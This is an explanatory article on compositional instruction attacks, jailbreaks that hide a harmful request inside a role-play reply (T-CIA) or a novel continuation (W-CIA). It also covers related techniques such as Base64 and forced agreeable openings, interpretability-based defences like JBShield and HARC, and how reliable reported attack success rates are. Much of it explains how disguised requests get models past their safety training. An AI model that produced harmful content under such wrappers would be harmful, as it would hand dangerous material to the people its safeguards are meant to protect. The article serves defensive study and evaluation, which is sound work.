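# Compositional Instruction Attacks: Harmful Requests Hidden in Talking and Writing Tasks

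## Safety training and the idea of a composed request

A compositional instruction attack (CIA) is a type of jailbreak, an input that gets an AI chatbot to answer a request its safety training should make it refuse. The attacker combines a harmful request with a harmless task, such as writing a reply or continuing a story, so that the whole looks harmless. Jiang, Chen and Tang (2023), of Sichuan University in China, named the attack in *Prompt Packer* and built a program that composes such requests automatically. They tested it on GPT-4 and ChatGPT, from the US company OpenAI, and on ChatGLM2-6B, a smaller Chinese model, and reported success rates of 83% or more.

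### Where refusals come from

Chatbots run on large language models, programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a very large and varied collection, and so picks up languages, facts, file formats, writing styles and a good deal of harmful knowledge. Further training teaches it to follow instructions. Safety training teaches it to refuse harmful requests and answer others. Typically, people or another AI model compare possible answers to the same request, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind of answer they prefer. When a user asks for help with a crime, the preferred answer is a refusal.

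Safety training gives the model a tendency learned from examples. The model still has the harmful knowledge from pretraining and the ability to write it down, so developers add other protections. Some put separate filters on the model's inputs and outputs, and most practise red teaming, in which they attack their own model to find requests that get through and then train against those.

The tendency to refuse is strong when requests are plainly worded. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3 on 32 harmful prompts taken word for word from the two companies' red-teaming material. GPT-4 gave an on-topic answer to 3% of them, and Claude v1.3 answered none. They then rewrote each prompt in 28 ways, and each model answered at least one rewritten version of every prompt.

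In their definition of a jailbreak attack, the attacker starts from a prompt P, which asks for something the model should refuse, and submits a modified prompt P′, hoping to get an on-topic response to P. The attacker works only through the chat window, without access to the model's internals. Safety training has covered P or many requests like it, but it may have covered nothing that resembles P′. The model then has to apply what it learned from one kind of wording to another.

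### Competing objectives and mismatched generalization

Wei and colleagues proposed two reasons why that extension fails. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions, and be safe, and an attacker can write a prompt that sets the first two goals against the third. Suppose the attacker tells the model to begin its answer with a cheerful phrase of agreement. The model complies because the instruction looks harmless and training discourages it from refusing harmless instructions. A refusal would then be a strange continuation, because in ordinary text people rarely agree to something and decline it in the next sentence. With this kind of opening, GPT-4 answered 22% of the 32 prompts. When the researchers replaced the agreeable phrase with a neutral greeting, the figure fell to 6%, which suggests that the agreement itself caused most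 of the effect. Claude v1.3 refused every prompt in both versions.

The conflict is built into the training. GPT-4's training draws on the method used for InstructGPT, another OpenAI model. That method rewards answers that people prefer, but it also penalises the model for drifting far from its pretrained state and for getting worse at predicting ordinary text. Safety is therefore one of several objectives, and a prompt can make the others outweigh it. Wei and colleagues conclude that a larger model trained in the same way would have the same problem.

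Mismatched generalization is the second failure mode. Pretraining uses much more text, of many more kinds, than safety training does, so a model has abilities that its safety training does not cover. *Jailbroken* illustrates this with Base64, a standard way of writing any data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. GPT-4 had learned to follow instructions in Base64 during pretraining, but its safety training probably contained few such examples or none. When both the request and the answer were in Base64, GPT-4 answered 34% of the prompts. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 3%, but its output was unclear in 91% of cases, mostly because it could not make sense of the input. Its lower figure therefore reflects a weaker ability to read Base64 rather than better safety.

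Neither company had opened its model or training data to the researchers, who describe these experiments as indirect confirmation of the explanation. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still called the two failure modes a prominent hypothesis and said that the specific reasons safeguards fail were not sufficiently understood.

Later work has mostly strengthened the case for mismatched generalization. In *Forewarned is Forearmed*, Liu, Sheng and colleagues (2025) describe a mismatch between the requests in safety-training collections and those that attackers write, which leaves developers patching one attack after another. When they generated artificial jailbreak-like requests to fill the gap and added them to the training data, attacks succeeded much less often on three families of open models, as one would expect if missing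 examples were part of the cause. *LLM Alignment--Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations* (2026) tests what happens when harmful requests are transformed but keep their meaning. On HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, the safety failures of the small model Llama3-8B rose from 14% to 66%, and those of Gemma-7B from 11% to 56%. In a companion test on larger open models, usefulness on ordinary tasks changed by at most four percentage points. So the transformations mainly weakened the models' refusals and left them able to work with the text.

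Newer models show the pattern too, though unevenly. *aiXamine* (2026), a broad evaluation that includes frontier models, found a 47-point gap between categories in its jailbreak tests. It compares current safety training to overfitting, in which a program learns its training examples too closely. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) combined attack techniques that OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b could largely resist one at a time, which raised the success rate from 14.3% to 71.4%. By contrast, *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026) recorded consistently negligible jailbreak success against Anthropic's Claude models, though 45% against one DeepSeek model. Refusals can evidently generalise much further than they did in 2023, at least to the attacks in that benchmark.

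### The composed request

Jiang and colleagues set out their problem in a short piece of notation. Let f(p) stand for the model's reaction to a prompt p, with f(p) = 1 if the model answers and f(p) = 0 if it refuses. Take a harmless prompt p_i, which the model would answer, and a harmful prompt p_h, which it would normally refuse. The attacker looks for a transformation g that combines the two into a single new prompt, such that

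f(g(p_i, p_h)) = 1.

Here p_i supplies the wrapper task, the harmless job in which the harmful request is placed, and g is the procedure for placing it there. Writing the two prompts one after the other is a poor choice of g, since the model could answer the harmless one and refuse the harmful one. A useful g merges them, so that doing the harmless task involves answering the harmful request.

Jiang and colleagues say that the defender also needs to know g. A developer who has only a list of harmful prompts p_h can train the model to refuse those prompts, but an attack uses g(p_i, p_h), which may look nothing like them. A developer who knows g can apply it to the whole list to generate as many disguised requests as needed for testing or training the model. The paper justifies building an automatic attack on the grounds that it supplies data for defence. The argument is sound, but it covers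 only the transformations a defender knows about, and an attacker can still look for another g.

*Prompt Packer* attributes the existence of such a g to the examples used in safety training. Developers collect harmful prompts and train against them, and most of these prompts have a single, visible intent. A model can do well on them by connecting openly harmful wording with refusal. A composed request has a second, harmful intent beneath the visible one, which is to write something. Jiang and colleagues argue that models trained mostly on single-intent examples are poor at spotting this underlying intent. They name better intent recognition as the direction for future work, meaning that a model would work out what a request is really for before deciding whether to answer it.

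*Intent-Hiding Jailbreaks* (2026), a later study of the same class of attack, adds a reason that does not depend on the training examples. To be useful, a model has to read a request together with the instructions around it, because context often changes what a request means. But an attacker chooses that context and can use it to mislead the model about the purpose of the request.

The single-intent diagnosis resembles mismatched generalization, but the source of unfamiliarity is different. Base64 text looks unlike safety-training data, whereas a composed request uses ordinary prose about ordinary activities and is unfamiliar because it places one purpose inside another. Competing objectives could also explain the behaviour. The wrapper task is a legitimate instruction, which the model has learned to carry out, so the model might detect the harmful purpose and continue anyway because the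 task has a stronger influence on its response. A high success rate is consistent with both explanations, so it does not show whether the model misses the second intent or detects it and gives it too little weight. The claim that single-intent examples dominate GPT-4's safety-training data is also an inference from the model's behaviour, because the composition of that data is not public.

The equation also leaves something out. It asks only that the model answer, and a composed prompt can get an answer that is of no use to the attacker. Jiang and colleagues therefore count an attack as successful only if it meets three conditions:

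- The model does not refuse.
- The answer is specific and on topic, so that it responds to the harmful request itself.
- The content of the answer is harmful.

Each condition excludes a different kind of false success. A model that continues a story but takes the plot in another direction has not refused, but it fails the second condition. A model that replies to a provocation in character but politely may meet the first two conditions and fail the third. *Jailbroken* used a looser standard, counting any on-topic response to a harmful prompt as a success regardless of its quality or accuracy, so the two papers' success rates are not directly comparable.

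### From handmade prompts to an automatic method

Hiding a request in a role or a story was not new in 2023. Soon after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, users began to share jailbreaks on social media, many of which relied on elaborate role-play. The best known, DAN, gave the model a dense set of instructions for playing a character. Wei and colleagues took several popular prompts from a website where people voted on them and tested them with 32 harmful requests. With the most effective prompt, GPT-4 answered 75% of the requests and GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 97%.

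Claude v1.3 refused every one of these role-play attacks. There is evidence that Anthropic had trained it specifically against harmful role-play. This training also led the model to refuse a harmless control question in the same role-play form, which is an example of over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. Training against one kind of attack does not necessarily protect a model against others. The strongest combination of techniques still got Claude v1.3 to answer more than 80% of the prompts.

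*Prompt Packer* appeared on 16 October 2023, three months after *Jailbroken*, as a preprint that had not yet been peer reviewed. It automated work that people had been doing by hand with role-play and fiction. The paper describes two variants. T-CIA wraps the request in a task to reply in the voice of an assigned character, and W-CIA wraps it in a task to continue a novel. Automation matters for defence because a program can write a new wrapper for each request, whereas a handmade prompt circulates as a more or less fixed text that a developer can recognise and train against.

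The paper seems to have remained a preprint. In April 2024, *Shuyu Jiang*, the first author's page in the computer-science bibliography dblp, listed it only as a preprint, and no later journal or conference version under the same title has been found. The group extended the idea to other tasks in *Decomposition, Synthesis, and Attack* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), published in the *IEEE Internet of Things Journal*. Its six authors include all three from the original paper.

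Researchers still use the category. *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that reason step by step before answering, lists the compositional instruction attack among its attack strategies and gives talking and writing tasks as examples. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), a Huawei study, tested 56 jailbreak techniques on 32 open models and found that role-play, an older technique, is still one of the main ways to get them to misbehave.

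## How the talking and writing variants disguise a request

T-CIA and W-CIA both begin by having a model turn the harmful request into material for a wrapper task. A second prompt then asks the target model to perform that task. The attacker only exchanges text with a chatbot, so they don't need access to the model's parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. In the experiments of Jiang and colleagues, the model under attack also wrote the disguise.

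### A reply in character

The first stage of T-CIA has the model infer from the harmful request what sort of person is speaking, which produces a short description of an unpleasant character. The reply stage combines that description with the original request and asks for an answer in the character's voice. A judge model then checks the answer. If the answer is harmless, the program tries again, up to a fixed limit.

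Jiang and colleagues derived the character's traits from their three conditions for a successful attack. The character should resemble someone who would make such a request, because they expect this to prevent a refusal. It should also fit the subject of the request, so that the answer is specific, and be negative, so that the content is harmful.

T-CIA changes the setting around the harmful request but leaves the original words visible in the reply stage. It hides only the attacker's purpose, which is to get the answer rather than a piece of dialogue. This makes T-CIA an imperfect example of a hidden intention, which matters for explaining why the attack works.

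### The appeal to similarity and attraction

According to the similarity-attraction principle in psychology, people prefer to interact with others whose personalities resemble their own. Jiang and colleagues support it with a 2017 study by Youyou and colleagues, which found similar personalities among couples and friends. They reason that safety training gives a model a helpful, honest and harmless persona, and that the model refuses a harmful request because this persona clashes with the requester's personality. If the model takes on a matching persona, it should stop refusing. They suggest that models may follow such psychological patterns because they learn from text that people wrote.

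A simpler account is that the model follows an instruction to play a role, and the role calls for an unpleasant answer. This is a case of competing objectives and doesn't require attraction between personalities. Both accounts predict that T-CIA will work, but they differ on whether the character's resemblance to the questioner matters. If similarity is the cause, a character who resembles the questioner should get more answers than an equally unpleasant character who does not. A pleasant character who resembles the questioner in other ways should also reduce refusals. If the model is only following the role, resemblance should make no difference as long as the role calls for an answer.

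The available evidence favours the simpler account. The handmade role-play prompts that Wei and colleagues tested used much the same text for every request, so they could not match each questioner, yet the best of them usually worked on GPT-4. Jiang and colleagues also ran T-CIA on harmless instructions and still obtained harmful replies. A harmless instruction gives little reason to infer an unpleasant questioner, so the negative character in those runs probably came from the attack's instructions. However, the models refused fewer of these requests even without the attack, so the result is better evidence of where the harmful content comes from than of why the models stop refusing.

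The researchers also converted the character descriptions into numerical vectors with a sentence-similarity model and plotted them in two dimensions. Characters from successful attacks lay closer together than characters from failed ones. Perhaps one general type of unpleasant character works for many requests, in which case the character need not closely match each questioner. But similar requests would also produce similar characters, and the plot is consistent with both explanations.

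An ablation, which removes one part of a method at a time, could settle the matter, but *Prompt Packer* doesn't include one. Its only baseline is the bare request, so its results can't separate the effects of the inferred character, its negativity, the dialogue format, the demand for detail and the repeated attempts. A useful test would replace the inferred character with a stock unpleasant one, or a neutral one, and keep the reply stage and the number of attempts the same. For now, role-following explains everything the paper reports, and similarity-attraction adds a claim about matching that nobody has tested.

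### A request inside a novel

W-CIA has the model rewrite a harmful request as a writing assignment that makes the request part of a novel's plot. Jiang and colleagues describe this step as challenging because a model would normally refuse to prepare an outline that contains the answer. They wrote one example by hand and relied on in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. In the storytelling stage, the attacker gives the model the assignment and asks it to continue the novel.

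The same three conditions apply. The novel provides a harmless reason to write, which is meant to prevent a refusal. The plot depends on a detailed answer, so a continuation that follows the plot will be on topic, and the plot still centres on the harmful act. Unlike T-CIA, W-CIA can omit the request's original wording when it asks for the final answer.

The two variants also suit different kinds of harm. T-CIA examples include insults, prejudice, personal information and misinformation. W-CIA is designed to elicit methods for carrying out a harmful act, so the researchers tested it only on 100 requests for harmful behaviour.

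Jiang and colleagues based W-CIA on the idea that models judge harm mainly in real-world behaviour and rarely restrict what happens in a novel. This leniency has a good reason. Crime and cruelty are common subjects in fiction, and a chatbot that refused to write about them would be over-refusing and of little use to a novelist.

Depicting an act is different from explaining how to do it. A novel can say that a character forged a passport without giving the method. If it does give a working method, readers can use it despite the fictional setting. Similarly, anyone can copy an insult written for a character and send it to a real person.

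Because fiction permits invention, the model may write steps that sound convincing but would fail. A chapter that looks dangerous is therefore weak evidence that its instructions are accurate, but the fictional setting does not guarantee that they are wrong.

As with T-CIA, the experiments do not isolate the proposed cause. Placing a request in a story also changes its wording, length and level of detail. Testing whether fiction itself makes the model less likely to refuse would require comparing the novel-writing task with an equally detailed nonfiction task on the same subject, and *Prompt Packer* does not make that comparison.

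### Looking inside the model

The single-intent diagnosis is a claim about what happens inside the model, so success rates cannot show whether it is true. The *S-Eval* benchmark (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2024), run on 21 models, includes the compositional instruction attack as one of ten attacks, but it also scores models only on their answers.

Open models, whose parameters are public, can provide more direct evidence. Each layer of a model represents each token (a word or piece of a word) as a long list of numbers. Many researchers think a concept corresponds to a direction in this space of numbers. They can then estimate how active the concept is from how far a representation points in that direction, and add or subtract the direction to see how the model's behaviour changes.

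*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used this approach to study whether refusing a request and judging it harmful are the same thing inside a model. The paper examined the model's representations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, which includes formatting markers after the instruction. The representations grouped by whether the request was harmful at the end of the instruction, and by whether the model would refuse at the end of the whole prompt.

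The researchers then took harmless requests and added a question about whether the request could cause harm. Pushing the representation in the harmfulness direction changed the model's answer from "No" to "Certainly", while pushing it in the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No". In a LessWrong discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, a reader objected that answering "No" is different from declining to answer, so the refusal direction might not control refusal at all. The researchers replied that it mainly triggers the words a model uses to refuse, and that the meaning of those words depends on the context. In their account, refusal is therefore a fairly shallow signal, but still separate from the judgement of harm. Jailbreak prompts lowered the refusal signal overall, but the harmfulness signal stayed high for some of them.

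### JBShield: harmful content and the pull towards compliance

In *JBShield*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025) examined whether models recognise harmful content in jailbreak prompts. They studied nine attacks on five open models from the Mistral, Vicuna and Llama families, each with 7 to 13 billion parameters. They used 850 harmless prompts, 850 harmful ones and 32,600 jailbreak prompts.

Let e(x) be the representation of the last token of prompt x at a given layer. The researchers paired harmful prompts h_i with harmless prompts b_i at random and calculated the differences

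e(h_i) − e(b_i).

They then used singular value decomposition, a standard method for finding the main pattern in a table of numbers, to extract the direction that best summarises these differences. They call this direction the toxic concept. They got a second version of it by comparing jailbreak prompts with harmless ones, and a "jailbreak concept" by comparing jailbreak prompts with plain harmful ones.

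Zhang and colleagues interpreted each direction by finding the words in the model's vocabulary that align with it most closely. For plain harmful prompts on Mistral-7B, these included "caution" and "warning". The same words appeared for several jailbreaks, which suggests that the model still detected the harmful content. The jailbreak concept often aligned with words of agreement, such as "sure" and "yes". For AutoDAN, an automated attack that uses role-play, it aligned with "character" and "persona". They conclude that the jailbreak concept overrides the toxic one and turns a refusal into compliance.

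Their defence, also called JBShield, flags a prompt as a jailbreak when both concepts are active. Its average detection accuracy was 0.95. For flagged prompts, it strengthens the toxic concept and weakens the jailbreak concept by changing the model's representations H at two selected layers:

- H + δ_t v_t, where v_t is the toxic direction and δ_t sets the size of the change.
- H − δ_j v_j, where v_j is the jailbreak direction and δ_j sets the size of the change.

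Across the five models, this reduced the average attack success rate from 61% to 2%. Without the toxic step the rate was 12%, and without the jailbreak step it was 13%. These interventions are stronger evidence than the word lists because they show that changing the directions changes what the model does.

The evidence for recognition is uneven, though. For Puzzler, an attack that replaces the request with indirect clues, the supposed toxic concept on Mistral-7B produced no readable words related to harm. Comparing jailbreaks to harmless prompts is also a problem because they differ in form as well as content. The researchers checked this by replacing the harmful content of 850 AutoDAN prompts with harmless content. Three of the models then registered the toxic concept in only 23 to 79 of the prompts, but Mistral-7B registered it in 692 and Vicuna-13B in 686. On those two models, the measure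 seems to respond to the role-play itself, which is a serious weakness if it is applied to T-CIA.

### HARC: different attacks suppress different signals

Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, measured harmfulness and refusal separately, and found that jailbreaks do not all work in the same way. They concentrated on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. They obtained the two directions from 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts, by subtracting the average representation of one set from that of the other. They then examined three attacks:

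- DAN, which assigns the model a persona, left the harmfulness signal intact on Llama and suppressed the refusal signal.
- PAIR, in which another model repeatedly rewrites the request, suppressed the harmfulness signal on Llama and activated the refusal signal.
- CodeAttack, which presents the request as a coding task, suppressed both signals on Llama and Qwen.

DAN and PAIR were harder to tell apart on Qwen, where both kept moderate to high levels of the harmfulness and refusal signals. On both models, the harmfulness signal reappeared while the model was writing its answer, strongly for DAN and PAIR and more weakly for CodeAttack. A model can therefore miss the harm in a prompt, detect it in its own answer, and continue writing. The refusal signal also returned for DAN and PAIR, but too late to change the answer.

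Chua and colleagues used these results to design a form of further training that ties the two signals together. On harmful prompts, the method adds the penalty

max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref),

where p_harm and p_ref measure how strongly each direction is active and m is the required level. The penalty disappears only when both are active enough. A corresponding penalty discourages both signals on harmless prompts, and the method applies the same idea to the model's answers.

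The researchers scored the harmfulness of answers to four attacks from 0 to 1, based on a judge model's ratings. The mean score measures average severity, not the share of attacks that succeeded, although the paper calls it an attack success rate. It fell from 0.430 to 0.092 on Llama and from 0.632 to 0.133 on Qwen. Refusals of harmless requests on XSTest, a test of over-refusal, also fell, from 10.9% to 3.5% on Llama and from 9.1% to 2.6% on Qwen.

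Ordinary refusal training accounts for only part of the improvement. In a comparison on three of the attacks, training on refusals while preserving the model's normal behaviour on harmless prompts gave a mean score of 0.233 on Llama and 0.400 on Qwen. Adding the penalties reduced these to 0.120 and 0.173. CodeAttack remained the hardest to stop, with scores of 0.290 and 0.340 after the full training. The researchers attribute this to the weak harmfulness signal, since their method can only strengthen an existing signal.

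Of the four attacks in the set, DeepInception most resembles W-CIA. It places a request inside layers of imagined scenes. Before the training, it scored 0.245 on Llama, the lowest of the four attacks, and 0.637 on Qwen, so any leniency towards fiction seems to vary a good deal between models. The training reduced the score to 0.010 on both, but the researchers did not trace how DeepInception affects the two signals.

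### Missing the harm and failing to act on it

Zhang and colleagues cite *Prompt Packer*, but their nine attacks do not include T-CIA or W-CIA, and Chua and colleagues did not test either variant. The findings of both studies apply to compositional attacks only by analogy, and the analogy suggests a different conclusion for each variant.

Like DAN, T-CIA puts an explicit request next to instructions for playing a character. If it affects models as DAN affected Llama, the model detects the harm and answers anyway, and the single-intent diagnosis is wrong for this variant. W-CIA is more like PAIR, because it rewrites the request. The diagnosis is more plausible for W-CIA, at least while the model is reading the prompt, but the harm may become detectable once the model starts to write the scene.

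Researchers could check this on ChatGLM2-6B, the one open model that Jiang and colleagues attacked. They would need to compare both signals on T-CIA and W-CIA prompts with the same signals on harmless role-play and story prompts of the same form, to avoid the false alarms seen on Mistral-7B. Outsiders cannot run this test on GPT-4 or ChatGPT, because OpenAI has not released either model's parameters.

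Jiang and colleagues propose better intent recognition, which could help a model that doesn't recognise the harm in a disguised request but would do little for one that recognises it and complies anyway. The second kind of model needs a stronger link between recognising harm and refusing, including while it is writing an answer.

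## What the reported success rates measure

The claim that safety training fails against compositional attacks is based on a few attack success rates (ASRs), most of them above 90%. An ASR is the share of requests for which at least one permitted attempt produces an answer that a judge model classifies as harmful and on topic. It therefore depends on the choice of requests, the number of attempts and the judge model, as well as on the disguise.

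### The 2023 experiments

Jiang and colleagues attacked GPT-4, ChatGPT (in the version that ran on gpt-3.5-turbo) and ChatGLM2-6B. They took their prompts from four collections:

- Safety-Prompts is a Chinese benchmark for assessing model safety. The researchers used prompts from seven of its scenarios, including insults, physical harm, mental health and privacy.
- Harmless Prompts supplied 100 benign instructions.
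- The Forbidden Question Set contains 390 harmful questions that GPT-4 wrote and people reviewed. They cover 13 kinds of use that OpenAI's policy prohibits.
- AdvBench supplied 100 "harmful strings", which are pieces of harmful text, and 100 "harmful behaviours", which are instructions to do something harmful.

ChatGPT also acted as the judge model. Each time the judge rejected an answer, the program tried again with a new disguise, making up to 10 attempts with T-CIA and 5 with W-CIA. The researchers set the target's temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, to 1.0 so that the attempts would differ, and set the judge's to 0.

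T-CIA succeeded on more than 95% of the prompts from Safety-Prompts and Harmless Prompts. On the two harmful collections, it reached at least 91% against ChatGPT and ChatGLM2-6B. Its lowest result was 83.5%, against GPT-4 on AdvBench. The table gives the W-CIA results on the 100 harmful behaviours. It includes the non-rejection rate (NRR), which is the share of requests that the model does not refuse, whatever its response contains.

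| Target model | ASR, W-CIA | ASR, original request | NRR, W-CIA | NRR, original request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 97% | 7% | 100% | 12% |
| ChatGPT | 96% | 6% | 100% | 6% |
| ChatGLM2-6B | 91% | 7% | 100% | 12% |

NRR can reach 100% even if the models refused some attempts. The paper plots NRR against the number of attempts, and it rises with each one, so the final figure apparently means that every request avoided a refusal at least once in five tries.

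GPT-4 resisted T-CIA better than the other two models, but W-CIA succeeded most often against it. With only 100 requests, the differences in the table could be due to chance. Ability may also matter, because W-CIA requires the target to write a convincing assignment and then follow it. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JailMeter*, found that attacks sometimes succeed less often against smaller models because these models cannot follow a complicated jailbreak and stray from the request. That would fit ChatGLM2-6B, which answered all 100 requests but gave nine answers that failed the judge's test.

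### Success without a harmful request

The figure of more than 95% comes from the collections that provide the least evidence about hidden requests. Harmless Prompts contains no harmful requests to hide, so the condition that the answer respond to the harmful request cannot apply. A success there is an abusive or otherwise harmful reply to an ordinary instruction, which users could reasonably object to.

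The same problem affects Safety-Prompts, though less severely. Jiang and colleagues also describe its prompts as less aggressive than those in the harmful collections and closer to everyday instructions. Because models refused such prompts less often even without the attack, much of T-CIA's gain of more than 90 percentage points on the two collections probably came from changing what the models said rather than whether they answered.

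Also, half of the AdvBench items are harmful strings rather than requests. For these, T-CIA asks for a character's reply to someone who has just said the string, and a reply that agrees or says something similarly harmful could be enough for a success. GPT-4's 83.5% corresponds to 167 of 200 items, so it combines the strings with the instructions. The Forbidden Question Set and the 100 harmful behaviours better test whether a disguise gets a model to answer a question it would otherwise refuse.

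### What ten attempts add

If each attempt on a request succeeds independently with probability p, the probability of at least one success in N attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to show how a weak attack can get a high score. A method that works on 1% of attempts succeeds on about 60% of requests if each request is tried 90 times.

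For T-CIA, the formula gives a success rate of 83.5% in ten attempts when p is about 16.5%. For W-CIA, which allowed five attempts, p is about 50% for GPT-4, 48% for ChatGPT and 38% for ChatGLM2-6B. Treating the attempts as independent is a fair approximation because the program rebuilt the disguise each time and did not use information from earlier failures.

The 16.5% figure depends on the less safe assumption that all requests are equally difficult. If instead some requests succeeded on every attempt and the rest never did, retries would add nothing, and the success rate on the first attempt would already be 83.5%. Any mixture of easy and hard requests falls between these extremes, so 16.5% is the lowest average rate per attempt that fits the result. The paper reports that success rates climbed steadily with repetition, which rules out the upper extreme.

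Nguyen and colleagues ran DeepInception, the nested-story attack, on the small open model Vicuna-7B. It succeeded on 32% of requests when the model gave one answer to each, and on 66% when it gave five. The formula, which assumes that all requests are equally difficult, gives about 85% for five answers, so some requests were probably much harder than others.

A low success rate per attempt does little to reassure a developer, because an attacker can use a program to repeat the attack. The per-attempt rate is more useful for judging how much the disguise contributes, since ordinary requests may also succeed if repeated often enough. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, draw an analogy to a medical trial. A new treatment's two-year survival rate could be higher than an old treatment's three-year rate without the new treatment being better.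 Similarly, a best-of-ten success rate and a one-attempt success rate measure different things, even though researchers call both ASR.

Jiang and colleagues describe their baseline only as the original prompts without the disguise. They state attempt limits for T-CIA and W-CIA but none for the baseline, which suggests that each original prompt got one try. If so, the table compares success rates over five tries with success rates over one. Five tries should raise a 7% baseline to about 30% at most, and to less than that if a few easy requests account for most of the successes. GPT-4's 97% under W-CIA would still be more than three times as high.

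Nguyen and colleagues measured the effect of repetition directly on another model, Llama 2-7B. They sent it 50 unmodified AdvBench requests and collected 100 answers to each, at a temperature of 0.8. No request succeeded with a single answer. With 100 answers per request, the success rate was 100% according to a check for refusal phrases, 80% according to a trained classifier, and 50% according to a judge model that also scored how specific and convincing the answers were. The rate was about 42% in an informal manual check.

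Repetition alone can defeat a refusal, though it took many more attempts than Jiang and colleagues allowed. If the 50 requests were equally difficult, a 50% success rate within 100 attempts would imply about 7% within ten. The models differ, so this is only a rough guide, but retries seem unlikely to explain most of W-CIA's advantage. Running the original requests five or ten times would have settled the question with little extra work.

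Temperature also affects the comparison. Jiang and colleagues attribute the gains from repetition to randomness in how models choose words, which temperature controls. In an experiment with 100 harmful prompts, Chouldechova and colleagues found that raising the temperature left the average one-attempt success rate mostly unchanged until the highest settings, but made success probabilities vary much more from prompt to prompt. Two experiments at different temperatures could therefore report similar rates for one attempt and quite different rates for ten.

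### A judge that decides when to stop

In the 2023 experiments, ChatGPT judged each attempt, and the program stopped and recorded a success as soon as ChatGPT accepted one. If ChatGPT wrongly rejected an attempt, the attack lost that attempt but could still succeed on the next, whereas a wrong acceptance stayed in the results as a success.

False positives accumulate when an attack counts as successful if the judge accepts any one of several attempts. If the judge wrongly accepts 5% of failed answers and its errors are independent, an attack that never works would score about 23% with five attempts and 40% with ten. The 5% is hypothetical because nobody has published the ChatGPT judge's false-positive rate.

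The damage is smaller when an attack often works. Let s be the probability that an attempt really succeeds and f the probability that the judge accepts a failed answer. If the judge never rejects a real success, it accepts an attempt with probability

s + (1 − s)f.

If all requests are equally difficult, the judge accepts about 16.5% of T-CIA attempts on GPT-4. If it wrongly accepts 5% of failed attempts, about 12% of attempts really succeed, and roughly a quarter of the recorded successes are false. The success rate would then fall from 83.5% to about 61%. The same calculation lowers W-CIA's rate on GPT-4 from 97% to about 92%, a smaller drop because real successes would usually end the search before the judge made a mistake.

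These errors affect the baseline less because models refused most of the original requests, and a plain refusal is easy to classify. A failed attack is more likely to produce a reply in character or a chapter of a novel, which the judge can mistake for a success.

Jiang and colleagues had human evaluators check 200 of the judge's verdicts, picked at random. The evaluators agreed with 90.2% of those for T-CIA and 82.0% of those for W-CIA. The researchers describe this as good consistency, but the agreement rate doesn't separate answers the judge wrongly accepted from answers it wrongly rejected, and only wrong acceptances inflate the success rate. The researchers also don't report how many of the 200 verdicts were acceptances.

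We can roughly limit the effect of the judge's errors by making the pessimistic assumption that all the sampled verdicts were acceptances, so that every disagreement was a false positive. The judge's precision, the share of its acceptances that are correct, would then be 82.0% for W-CIA. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) recommends multiplying a success rate by the judge's precision. Using the judge's precision for each attack, this would reduce W-CIA's 97% on GPT-4 to about 80% and T-CIA's 83.5% to about 75%. Both figures are still far above the baseline, but they rely on a small sample and on human evaluators whose instructions the paper does not describe.

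Later judges have done much worse than this on hard cases. *A Coin Flip for Safety* compares automatic judges with 6,642 human-verified labels for answers from four open models. Across several attacks, the judges did only slightly better on average than a coin flip. The distortion was largest for Best-of-N, an attack that makes small random changes to a request and can try up to 10,000 times, because many of its successes came from the judge's mistakes. The comparison is deliberately severe, because people labelled only answers that one automatic judge had already accepted, which leaves out the many plain refusals that judges get right. T-CIA and W-CIA also allow far fewer attempts than Best-of-N, so their rates should be less distorted.

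### Stories and the choice of judge

The most relevant disagreement between judges concerns DeepInception, an attack that uses fiction. Nguyen and colleagues tested it and seven other attacks on Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B, using the same 50 AdvBench requests for each model. The trained classifier counted no successes in DeepInception's 150 cases. The judge model, which followed a published scoring guide called StrongREJECT, counted 56 (37.3%), and the check for refusal phrases gave a success rate of 66%. DeepInception produced one answer per request, so all three methods judged the same answers.

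The experiment does not show which judge was right. The classifier may fail to recognise harmful instructions inside a story, or the judge model may count a plot as harmful when it sounds dangerous but explains little. Finding out which would require human labels for the individual answers. According to the judge model, Vicuna also answered 24% of the original requests, so DeepInception's 32% on Vicuna was a small improvement over the baseline. On the other two models, which answered none of the original requests, DeepInception reached 30% and 50%.

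The same experiments show why NRR is a poor substitute for ASR. When the researchers translated requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Hmong, the refusal-phrase check counted 96.0% of the attacks as successful, while the judge model counted 2.7%. Of 50 Vicuna answers the researchers examined, 31 only translated the request back into English. W-CIA's NRR of 100% could include similar failures, so its result depends heavily on the judge.

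Answers are harder to judge when they contain material irrelevant to the original harmful question, which Huang and colleagues call "jailbreak noise". They collected GPT-4o mini's answers to 11 attacks, including DeepInception and DAN, and removed those that contained refusal phrases. People then labelled whether each of the remaining 330 completely answered the original question. The published scores imply that only 73 (22%) did.

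Existing judges made very different mistakes on these answers. The three judges below come from earlier benchmarks, and all run on GPT-4o mini. Recall is the share of real successes that a judge accepts.

| Judge | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 53% | 81% |
| StrongREJECT | 69% | 26% |
| JailbreakRadar | 24% | 99% |
| JailMeter | 93% | 95% |

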